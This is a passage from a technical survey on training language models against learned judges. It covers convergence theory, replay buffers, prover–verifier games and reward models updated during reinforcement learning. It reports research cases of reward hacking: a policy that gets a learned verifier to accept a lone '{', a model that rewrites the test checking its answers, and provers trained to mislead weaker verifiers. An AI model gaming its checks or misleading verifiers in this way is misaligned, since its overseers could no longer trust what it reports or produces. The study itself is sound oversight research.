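Korpelevich proved in 1976 that extragradient converges when each player's loss is convex in that player's own parameters, gradients change at a rate of at most L, and the step size is below 1/L. In 2018, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that optimistic updates converge with small steps when the payoff is linear in each player's parameters. Both results assume exact gradients. With noisy gradients and a fixed step size, the players keep moving around the equilibrium, as the models competing for users do. A neural network's loss is neither linear nor convex in its parameters, so the theorems are at best a guide to how networks behave near an equilibrium.

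**Entropy and KL penalties.** *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota et al., 2022) analyses penalties of strength α that pull each player towards a fixed reference strategy. An entropy penalty pulls towards choosing at random, and a KL penalty, common in training language models, pulls towards the model's original behaviour. With exact gradients and a step size of at most α/L², the latest strategies converge exponentially fast.

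This does not contradict the recurrence theorem, because the two results use regularisation differently. In the learning rules of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, payoffs accumulate while the regulariser stays the same size, so its relative influence fades. Sokota and colleagues apply the penalty at full strength on every step.

The players converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which may differ from that of the original game. In the xy game, if the penalty pulls the judge's slope towards 1 instead of 0, the pair settles at y = 0 and x = −0.2. The judge's slope is then correct, but the generator misses the real data by 0.2. A penalty on the generator alone would displace the judge instead. Sokota and colleagues therefore have to weaken the penalty over time, or move its reference point, to approach the original equilibrium.

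### Limits outside zero-sum games

Many judges and generators have goals that only partly conflict, and the usual learning rules can fail to reach equilibrium in such games. Learning is *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, as when a generator sees its judge's scores but not the judge's training objective. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the players' current strategies. It proves that no uncoupled rule of this type converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that rules with memory and random experimentation can avoid this limit, though such search can be very slow.

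Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (2023), removed the restriction to uncoupled learning. They constructed games in which no deterministic, continuous rule for updating current strategies can both reach equilibrium from every starting point and make the equilibria the only states where play can keep recurring. These games are finely balanced special cases, but for approximate equilibria with a small enough tolerance, they proved a similar result for a set of games that is not negligibly small.

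Both theorems concern guarantees that cover all games. They do not show that a particular judge and generator will fail to settle, and they do not contradict the positive results for zero-sum games. A method that works well on f = xy may fail when the judge also gets a reward that the generator does not lose.

### Replaying past opponents

A judge that trains only on the latest outputs may lose the ability to recognise older ones, which lets the generator reuse an old exploit. *Replay* counters this by mixing old examples or opponents into training. The idea goes back to *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1951. In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's whole history. Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

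In 2017, Shrivastava and colleagues used replay to train a network that made computer-generated images look realistic. In each of the judge's batches, half of the generated images came from the current network and half from a buffer of its earlier images. Some later image generators were trained with the same kind of buffer.

Damani and colleagues use a similar scheme for text. Half of the generated examples in each batch are recent, and half are a random sample of everything the generator has produced that passed an automatic check. If a trick dominated 10 of the first 100 training steps, it would still make up about a tenth of the historical half, so the judge would get about 26 examples of it in a batch with 512 generated examples.

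Replay helps only if the judge can reject several tricks at once. In the xy game, the judge has a single slope, so it cannot penalise both 1 and −1. When it trains on equal numbers of each, their effects on the slope cancel, and replay doesn't stop the circling. A larger network can learn to reject both.

Replay can also apply to whole opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes *fictitious self-play*, in which an agent trains against a uniform mixture of its past versions. This prevents cycles but wastes many games on opponents that are now too weak. *Prioritised* fictitious self-play chooses opponents according to the agent's chance p of beating them, for example in proportion to p(1 − p). With this weighting, an agent that beats three opponents 95%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in about 10%, 55% and 35% of its games.

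AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, is the best-known example. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) had its main agents play about half of their games against past players, selected by priority, and 35% against current versions of themselves. The remaining games were against opponents chosen to expose forgetting, including old versions that the agent could no longer beat. The pool of agents, called the league, also included *exploiters*, which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

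More recent systems vary the mixture of newer and older versions. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) picks the latest saved version with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses uniformly among older ones. Raising that probability makes training more relevant to the current opponent but reduces variety.

Replay does not always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents trained against their current selves did slightly better than agents trained against older versions in all three comparisons (43.5% versus 40.6% in the hardest). The paper suggests that the older versions made mistakes the agent had already learned to beat. Training was short, and the paper notes that varied opponents might help more in longer runs.

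*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), on another card game, shows how much the ranking of training recipes can depend on the opponents used to test them. One recipe reserved a minimum share of games for fixed outside opponents. Its agents held two language models to an average score of 7.3%, the best result of any recipe. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, they ranked 17.7th on average, while another recipe's agents averaged 5.4th despite a weaker result against the language models.

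### Measured cycling in language-model training

A reward curve that rises and falls is weak evidence of cycling, because the generator may be finding new tricks rather than repeating old ones, or the judge's scores may be noisy. Showing a cycle requires evidence that earlier behaviour has returned. Mescheder and colleagues noted that even for image GANs, no measure could reliably detect a failure to converge in high dimensions. Some language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026 show patterns that suggest cycling, but none clearly demonstrates repeated cycles.

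The strongest case is in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025). They trained one language model in two roles, a writer that answers questions and a critic that compares the writer's answer with an expert's. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, and the writer is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Half of the critic's examples came from a buffer of all past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer in training on mathematics problems, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie. The writer's accuracy was 35.4% without the buffer and 41.3% with it, a gap of slightly more than twice its standard error.

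Cai and colleagues conclude that the writer cycled through a fixed set of strategies that the critic had forgotten. The buffer's effect supports this, since replay directly counters forgetting. But they infer the repetition from the reward curve, and do not report which strategies recurred or test a later critic on earlier answers. A writer that kept finding new weaknesses in the critic as it forgot old ones could produce a similar curve.

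The critic's and writer's rewards were also not fully opposed. In mathematics, a tie gave the critic 0.55 and the writer 0.6, a total of 1.15, while a definite verdict gave them 1 in total. The critic therefore earned more reward on average by declaring a tie whenever it was less than 55% sure. With the buffer in place, its tie rate settled at about 70% after 150 steps. The tie option probably helped to steady training, since accuracy fell to 38.6% without it, but it also let the pair agree on ties without learning anything. On poetry, both roles' rewards swung up and down even with the buffer. The score on held-out prompts also swung but rose overall.

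Damani and colleagues observed swings in the generator's behaviour itself. When their judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories repeatedly became longer and shorter. Training was steadier when the judge read short summaries instead. Because length is easy to measure, these swings in length are the most direct sign in any of these experiments that a generator returned to earlier behaviour. However, length is only one feature, and two stories of the same length can differ in every other way.

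Damani and colleagues also trained a model on number puzzles where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back almost to zero, the only rise and fall in a run of roughly 120 steps. They suggest that the judge learned to recognise cheating once it became common. At the end of training the cheating rate was 1%, compared with more than 96% when they used the test's result without a judge. They also used several stabilising measures besides replay, such as updating the judge only when its accuracy fell below 80%, and report that the measures reduced instability without eliminating it.

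Outside language, *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) recorded one clear reversal. The judge's ability to separate real from generated data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, fell from about 0.62 to 0.51 by steps 20 to 25. It then recovered to about 0.64 as the generator began to exploit the judge and produce less realistic outputs. By step 50, the generator had lost most or all of its earlier gains. A full cycle would have required it to improve and deteriorate again similarly.

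### Adaptive critics without evidence of a cycle

Some experiments that look adversarial were not designed to reveal cycling. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) jointly trained a model that solves mathematics problems and a judge that marks short sections of the model's reasoning as sound or unsound. The model earns rewards for correct final answers and for sections the judge approves. The judge earns rewards for distinguishing the model's reasoning from reference solutions and for marks that agree with the correctness of the final answer. The judge's second reward makes the training partly cooperative, because both gain when the judge approves the reasoning behind a correct answer.

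| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With a frozen judge | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| With a judge that keeps learning | 61.3% | 44.3% |

As a freezing test, this comparison suggests that the judge's learning helped, although each gain over the frozen judge is less than one question on a 30-question competition. Liu and colleagues trained both models together for 400 steps and report no comparison between earlier and later versions. Even steady rotation could be hard to see in a run of that length. For example, a full turn in the xy game with steps of 0.01 takes about 630 steps.

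*RLAC* (2025) trains a generator and a critic with directly opposed rewards. The generator writes a short biography or a program, and the critic names one claim or test case that it predicts will fail. An external check decides which model earns the reward. On biographies, the generator's factual accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising to 0.889. The paper attributes the dip to a critic that had not yet learned to find real errors.

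On programming tasks, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while an adapting critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the one trained with the adapting critic. On biographies, a smaller generator trained with the frozen critic had slightly higher factual accuracy (0.825 against 0.817), partly because it stated fewer facts, with about 18 correct ones per biography instead of 22. These results are good evidence that a generator learns to evade a fixed critic's usual checks. They do not show whether an adapting critic forgets old errors, and three rounds would be too few to reveal a repeating pattern.

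A flat reward curve would not rule out problems either. Wang and colleagues expect judges and models that adapt to each other to converge on shared blind spots, and the rewards would then look stable. The critic that labeled every comparison a tie had also stopped fluctuating.

A more direct test would be to save the generator and judge at regular intervals and score every saved generator with every saved judge. If the judge improves steadily, later judges will still reject the outputs of earlier generators. If it forgets, the judge from step 300 may accept outputs from step 100 that the judge from step 150 rejected. A cycle would also require the generator at step 300 to have returned to writing like the generator at step 100, which researchers could check by comparing features of their outputs.

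*ShuttleArena* (2026) used a similar method for simulated badminton players, with 200 rallies for each pairing of saved versions. Some versions did unexpectedly well or badly against particular opponents, which the paper describes as possible evidence that the versions cannot be ranked in a single order of strength. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small reversals are weak evidence. For a language model with 20 saved generators and 20 saved judges, the test would need 20 sets of answers and 400 rounds of scoring, but no further training. None of the language-model experiments described here reports such a test.

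## Prover–verifier training: who adapts first and how fast

A judge can be useful even if it could not do the task itself. Someone who cannot solve a mathematics problem may still notice a wrong step in a solution. In a *prover–verifier game*, the candidate is a *prover* that argues for an answer, and the judge is a weaker *verifier* that decides whether to accept it. The verifier earns reward for deciding correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier accepts, so their rewards conflict only when the answer is wrong.

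The game's goals come from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. Soundness is hard to achieve because it must hold against every possible prover, including those not used in training.

### Eight orders of play

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game for neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They found that its equilibria are complete and sound only if the two sides choose their strategies in the right order. A strategy is a full rule for behaving, such as the weights of a trained network. The side that chooses first is the *leader* and the other is the *follower*. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower makes its best reply to the leader's strategy, and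 the leader takes that reply into account when choosing. If both sides choose at once, the relevant concept is the ordinary, or *Nash*, equilibrium.

In their small decision problem, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the prover sees it, and the prover always argues that it is 1. The prover can send the input itself or always send 2, which reveals nothing. The verifier can accept only message 1, accept everything, reject everything, or mix these rules. The verifier's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability of acceptance. In the table, the verifier's probabilities stay between 1% and 99% so that losses are finite.

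| Prover | Verifier | Verifier's average loss | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the input | Accepts only message 1 | 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Always sends 2 | Accepts only message 1 | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| Reveals the input | Accepts half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Always sends 2 | Accepts half the time | 1 | 1 |

If the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only message 1. The prover then does best by revealing the input, which gives it a loss of 3.33 instead of 6.64. As a result, the verifier is almost always right.

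If the prover moves first, revealing the input gives it a loss of 3.33, because the verifier will then reject every 0. If the prover instead always sends 2, the verifier can do no better than toss a coin, and the prover's loss is only 1. The prover's best strategy is therefore uninformative, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, both outcomes are equilibria. The prover gains nothing by revealing the input to a verifier that ignores all messages, and the verifier has no reason to use messages from a prover that always sends 2.

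It also matters when the verifier is given the problem. If it gets the problem before choosing a strategy, it can pick "always accept" or "always reject" to suit that problem, and it never learns to check anything. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight possible orders.

| Order | Number of orders | Is a complete and sound pair always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
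| Verifier chooses before the prover and before the problem appears | 2 | yes | yes |
| Both choose at once, then the problem appears | 1 | yes | no |
| Prover chooses, then verifier, then the problem appears | 1 | no | no |
| Problem appears before the verifier chooses | 4 | no | no |

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the result for a leading verifier can fail without restrictions on the strategies. They recover it by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds and by scoring both sides on the worst case instead of the average. If one claim in a thousand can fool a verifier, its average error is 0.1% but its worst-case error is 100%. Ordinary training lowers the average error, so a trained verifier may be accurate without being sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same distinction. It requires soundness against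 every prover but measures how often a model convinces the verifier over a distribution of inputs.

Anil and colleagues also trained small networks on images containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could process only part of each image, and the prover's message told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised either the prover or the messages themselves to make the verifier accept. The verifier still rejected all or nearly all false claims. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer, rejected none of them. It had never needed to check messages during training, which is a risk of rewarding agreement. These are the best results from four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

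### Helpful and misleading provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to OpenAI language models from the GPT-4 family, which are now well out of date, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A single prover model played two roles, helpful and misleading. In both, it earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the misleading one. The main verifier's pre-training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

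Each round trained the verifier and then the prover. The verifier learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Both models restarted from their original weights each time, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds. The known answers were a fixed reference because neither model could affect them.

Over successive rounds, misleading provers needed more training steps to produce wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones. The same was true of attackers that Kirchner and colleagues trained separately. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted three kinds of attack for 8,000 steps each, but two of the three could still defeat a verifier with a thousandth until round 4. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, perhaps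 because such a small model cannot check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself.

The helpful and misleading solutions also had to remain hard to tell apart by style. Under one reward scheme, their styles diverged so much that a very small classifier could separate them. The verifier could then judge by style instead of correctness, and its robustness did not improve steadily. The more successful scheme prioritized being convincing, and by the last round the small classifier did little better than chance.

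To measure the effect on people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 judgments. Training the prover only for correct answers had made its solutions hard to follow. People made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). With the game, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they judged the original model's. However, the prover achieved only about half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

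People also caught fewer of the misleading solutions from later rounds. This result is less reliable because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might arise because one text had to be both the model's working and an explanation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated the two jobs. They first trained a solver for correct answers and froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the solver's answer. A misleading version of the translator argued for wrong answers, as in the original game.

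| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so nearly equal accuracy is expected. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the misleading translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The comparison may also exaggerate the tax, because the prover in their ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof. Kirchner and colleagues' own provers lost much less accuracy, reaching about 60% compared with about 80% for correctness-only training.

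Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions of the game on a different task, in which a verifier decides whether a program meets its specification. They used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The two versions that let the verifier question one or two provers improved accuracy most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gap came from the training method, which kept only the attempts where the verifier decided correctly and so reinforced its initial tendency to reject. When they replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the true answers, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate too.

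Asking more questions helps only if the verifier can recognise a bad reply. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the standard guarantee. If a false claim survives each round of questioning with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q = 0.3 and five rounds, that bound is about 0.2%. But a language model without the relevant chemistry knowledge may miss the same error in all five rounds, which leaves the claim's chance of survival near 30%. *Trust but Verify* cautions that the guarantee's conditions do not automatically hold for a frozen language model, and it reports strong results in areas of science where its verifier had good background knowledge.

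Holding one side fixed avoids co-adaptation. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains a verifier for a fixed generator. It contrasts this with work by Amit and colleagues, who train a prover against a fixed verifier that is already sound.

### A game in which the judge must learn faster

When networks train together instead of taking turns choosing finished strategies, their relative learning speeds can partly replace the order of play. A fast learner has time to respond to each small change in a slow one, so the slow learner resembles a leader and the fast one a follower.

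For example, suppose a candidate controls x and tries to lower f, while a judge controls y and tries to raise it, where

f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4.

If the judge learns τ times as fast as the candidate, gradient dynamics give

dx/dt = x − 2y and dy/dt = τ(2x − y/2).

The matrix of these equations is

J = [1, −2; 2τ, −τ/2].

Its *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, is 1 − τ/2. Its determinant is 1 × (−τ/2) − (−2) × 2τ = 3.5τ. A two-variable system of this kind returns to x = y = 0 from every starting point exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is positive for every τ above zero, so stability depends on the trace, which is negative only if τ > 2.

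This is because f is −x²/2 when the judge is fixed at y = 0, so the candidate can lower f by moving away from x = 0 in either direction. But the judge's best reply to any x is y = 4x, which makes f equal to 3.5x², and that is lowest at x = 0. The point x = y = 0 is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium with the candidate as leader, but not a Nash equilibrium. The judge's reply deters the candidate from moving away only if it comes quickly enough.

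The table uses candidate steps of 0.01 and judge steps of 0.01τ.

| τ | Trace | Determinant | Size of the swings after 1,000 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −1 | 14 | 0.013 |

A faster judge does not always stop the cycling. In the earlier game f = xy, the trace is zero for every ratio τ, so changing τ only changes the speed of the cycling.

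A slow judge can also make training settle at the wrong point. Suppose the candidate changes x to lower f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, the judge changes y to raise it, and τ is the judge's speed relative to the candidate's. The trace is τ − 2 and the determinant is 2τ, so x = y = 0 is stable only if τ is below 2. At equal speeds, training settles there, even though the judge could raise f by moving y in either direction while x stays at 0. If the judge were more than twice as fast as the candidate, training would move away from that point.

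### What the convergence theorems cover

In 1997, Borkar proved a general result about two learners with noisy updates and shrinking steps. If the slower learner's steps become negligible compared with the faster one's, the slower learner behaves in the long run as if the faster one had always fully adapted to it. The theorem requires both learners to stay within bounds, the faster one to have a single stable response to each position of the slower one, and the slower one to converge when the faster one always gives that response.

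*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) applies this type of result to image generators by giving the judge and generator separate learning rates. It concludes that they converge to a local Nash equilibrium. It assumes, among other things, that the generator reaches a minimum of its own loss when the judge is held fixed, which rules out the first game above.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a local version of the leader–follower solution for such games in the zero-sum case, called a *local minimax point*. They prove that as τ grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient training are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, showed that a finite ratio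 is enough. Every strict local minimax point has a threshold τ* above which it is stable, and any other sufficiently regular resting point becomes unstable once τ is large enough. In the first game, τ* is 2.

These guarantees are local because the trace and determinant depend on how f curves at a single point. In the games above, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the results hold from any starting point. A neural network's curvature changes as its weights change, so the theorems apply only if training begins close enough to an equilibrium, and they don't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one. Fiez and Ratliff can calculate τ* for a known equilibrium, but a developer doesn't know in advance where training will end.

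A leader can also anticipate the follower's reply directly. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019), the leader's gradient includes the effect of its move on the follower. In the first game, the judge's reply changes by 4 for each unit of x, so the candidate would use the slope

(−x + 2y) + 4(2x − y/2) = 7x.

The candidate moves straight to zero regardless of the judge's position or the timescale ratio. For large networks, however, this method needs second derivatives that take too much computation to calculate exactly.

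### A slow prover is not necessarily a leader

Anil and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. A slow prover is a true leader only if it takes the verifier's reply into account, so this assumption does not by itself create the prover-led order that produces uninformative messages.

Suppose the prover in the small decision problem currently reveals each input half the time and otherwise sends 2. With a little smoothing, the verifier's best reply is to accept message 1 with probability 92%, message 2 with 50%, and message 0 with 8%. If the prover treats these probabilities as fixed, it will send 1 more often when the input is 1 and replace 0 with 2 when the input is 0, because both changes make acceptance more likely. Message 2 then becomes a sign that the input is 0, so the verifier accepts it less often. In the end the prover always sends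 1 when the input is 1, and the verifier accepts only that message.

Sending 1 more often makes message 2 less credible to the verifier. In this example, the slope of the prover's loss with respect to sending 1 is −0.61 if the calculation ignores that effect and +0.23 if it includes it. A prover that accounts for the verifier's response therefore sends 1 less often and eventually sends only 2. Anil and colleagues prove both outcomes for plain gradient descent on this problem.

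In a zero-sum game, the two slopes would be equal, because a small change in the judge's position has no first-order effect on f when the judge is already making its best reply. A slow learner therefore acts as a leader in such games without calculating anything extra. The prover–verifier game is not zero-sum, so the ratio alone does not determine who leads. Whether a game is zero-sum also matters when the leader does anticipate the other player's reply. Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, every stable resting point of their method is a Stackelberg equilibrium. They do not rule out other stable resting points in other games, but they show that training that starts close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium will probably end up near it.

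The verifier is a true leader only if the prover learns faster than it does and the verifier's updates account for how the prover will respond. Hammond and Adam-Day describe this method but did not use it in their experiments.

### Setting the ratio in practice

Developers can change the ratio through the two learning rates or through the number of judge updates per candidate update. With small steps, the two methods are nearly equivalent. In the first game, four judge updates of 0.01 have almost the same effect as one of 0.04. Anil and colleagues used five verifier updates per prover update in the message problem. For the images, one verifier update was enough, and they increased the number of prover updates to as many as 15 when the verifier's accuracy stayed high.

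The threshold of 2 does not apply to other systems. Even in the first game, writing the judge's position as y = 2u and training u instead would lower the threshold to 0.5, because each step in u moves y further. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's steps, so the ratio of two learning rates is only a rough guide to τ.

A very high ratio wastes computation. With a small, fixed step size for the judge, the first game converges fastest at a ratio of about 60. At 600, it needs about 20 times as many judge updates because the candidate hardly moves between them.

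In *alternating rounds*, one side trains for a long stretch while the other stays frozen. Training can still be unstable if the candidate's turn is too long, even when the judge is fully trained in every round. In the first game, if the judge reaches its best reply, y = 4x, and the candidate then takes n steps of 0.01, those steps multiply x by 8 − 7 × 1.01ⁿ.

| Candidate steps per round | Factor by which each round multiplies x |
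|---|---|
| 13 | 0.03 |
| 25 | −0.98 |
| 26 | −1.07 |
| 50 | −3.5 |

The candidate almost reaches equilibrium in one round with 13 steps, but with 26 or more it overshoots so far that each round ends further from equilibrium than the last.

Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover for thousands of steps per round, but they restarted it from its original weights, penalised it for moving far from them, and kept earlier solutions in the verifier's training data. In their main experiment, they ended a round when misleading solutions became as convincing as correct ones. Switching sides in response to an event like this, as RACE also does for reward models, adjusts the length of each turn to what the other side has learned.

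Updating the verifier more often than the prover cannot make up for a poor training signal. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover that broke claims about long texts into smaller claims and an estimator that judged how likely each one was to be true. The estimator updated five times as often as the prover. In their main experiment, with models of one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's behaviour barely changed and usually earned negative rewards. Models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either.

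Guan and Hou attribute the failure partly to incoherent subclaims and to noisy verdicts from the outside model that labelled them. They recommend checking those verdicts first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training both sides together.

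## Reward models and verifiers updated alongside the policy

People cannot grade every answer a language model writes during reinforcement learning, so developers often train a *reward model* to do it. The reward model learns from a set of labelled answers, then scores the answers of the *policy*, the language model being trained. The labelled answers date from before the policy's training began, but the policy keeps changing. A developer can keep the reward model fixed and accept that it will go out of date, or update it, which requires new labels and means that both models change during training.

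### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual procedure. Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the better one. The reward model then learns scores R₁ and R₂ for which the probability of preferring the first answer is

1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

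A lead of 2, for example, means that people would prefer the first answer 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy's answers become less like the pairs the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical result, called *overoptimisation*, in which the score keeps rising but quality by human standards improves only at first and then often declines.

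Developers usually apply a KL penalty to slow the drift. It subtracts β·log(π/π₀) from the reward, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and the original one give an answer. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so the penalty reduces the reward by only 0.0014 for an answer that has become a million times more likely. In their first round of training, quality fell sharply once the average of log(π/π₀) passed about 200, when the penalty was still only 0.02.

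The resulting exploits can be crude. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a policy on mathematics against a fixed learned verifier and used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to check samples. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgments. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or long meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

A reward model can also stop being useful even if the policy never exploits it. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so if the reward model gives all of them 9 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often scores were identical in a system that revised its scoring criteria on a fixed schedule. This happened on 27% to 32% of prompts up to step 800, then on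 44% at step 1,000.

Updating the reward model on the policy's current answers brings them back within its training distribution. But the same answer may receive different scores at different times, and the new examples need labels. If the policy or the reward model supplies those labels, an error in one can pass to the other.

### Cooper's joint updates

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model at every training step. The policy generates 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and the reward model scores each one against a reference answer. The policy learns from these scores, and the reward model then learns from a new pair of answers, one correct and one wrong.

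A rule-based program called Math-Verify supplies the correct example. It extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the reference, and Cooper picks one of the accepted answers at random. For the wrong example, a second language model rewrites the accepted answer so that its reasoning leads to a wrong result. If Math-Verify does not reject the rewritten version, the model tries again. The reward model then minimises

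−log σ(R₊ − R₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

which pushes the score of the correct answer, R₊, above the score of the wrong one, R₋. If Cooper cannot form a valid pair, it skips the problem.

Cooper treats positive and negative examples differently because Math-Verify's mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers. On a labelled test set, it accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct. It rejected 738, of which 204 were correct, and it rejected those largely because it could not read results in unusual formats. Its acceptances are therefore reliable labels, but training the reward model directly on its rejections would teach it that many correct answers are wrong.

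The table shows accuracy for two small policies, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. MATH500 is a set of 500 math problems. The averages cover five benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, average | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63% | 54.57% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55% | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 29.17% | 24.80% |
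| Cooper | 58.05% | 58.02% | 42.69% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% after about step 120, while its reward rose to nearly 1.0. Cooper's rewards stayed around 0.5. The table suggests that accuracy with the fixed reward model kept falling. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91% for that model, but their five benchmark scores average 29.17%, so the collapse was worse than the reported average indicates.

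Joint updates prevented the collapse, but so did using Math-Verify without a reward model. Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point for each policy. Math-Verify, the fixed checker that also supplied Cooper's labels, therefore accounted for most of the protection. A learned judge might add more in subjects where a rule rejects a larger share of good answers.

It is also unclear how the updates stop exploits. The wrong examples are made by rewriting correct answers, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own exploits, such as a lone bracket. Hong and colleagues suggest that the boundary the reward model draws between right and wrong answers moves as the policy changes. To test this, they could keep updating the reward model with pairs built from the original policy's answers. If that also prevented the collapse, the extra training would matter more than the fresh answers.

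Accuracy on a fixed test set does not predict whether a policy will learn to exploit a reward model during training. Cooper's reward model scored 89.42% on such a test, yet the policy later learned to exploit it when it was kept fixed. The version updated during training stayed around 89.7%. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a question writer, a solver and a judge together, and its judge improved from 92.61% to 93.95% on a standard test of reward models. This shows that joint training did not damage the judge's general ability, but it does not rule out that the solver could exploit the judge.

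### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Human labels arrive too slowly to update the reward model at every step, so developers using them usually retrain it in rounds. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with small models. They replaced human labellers with a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model, which let them measure "true" quality throughout. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the fixed model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

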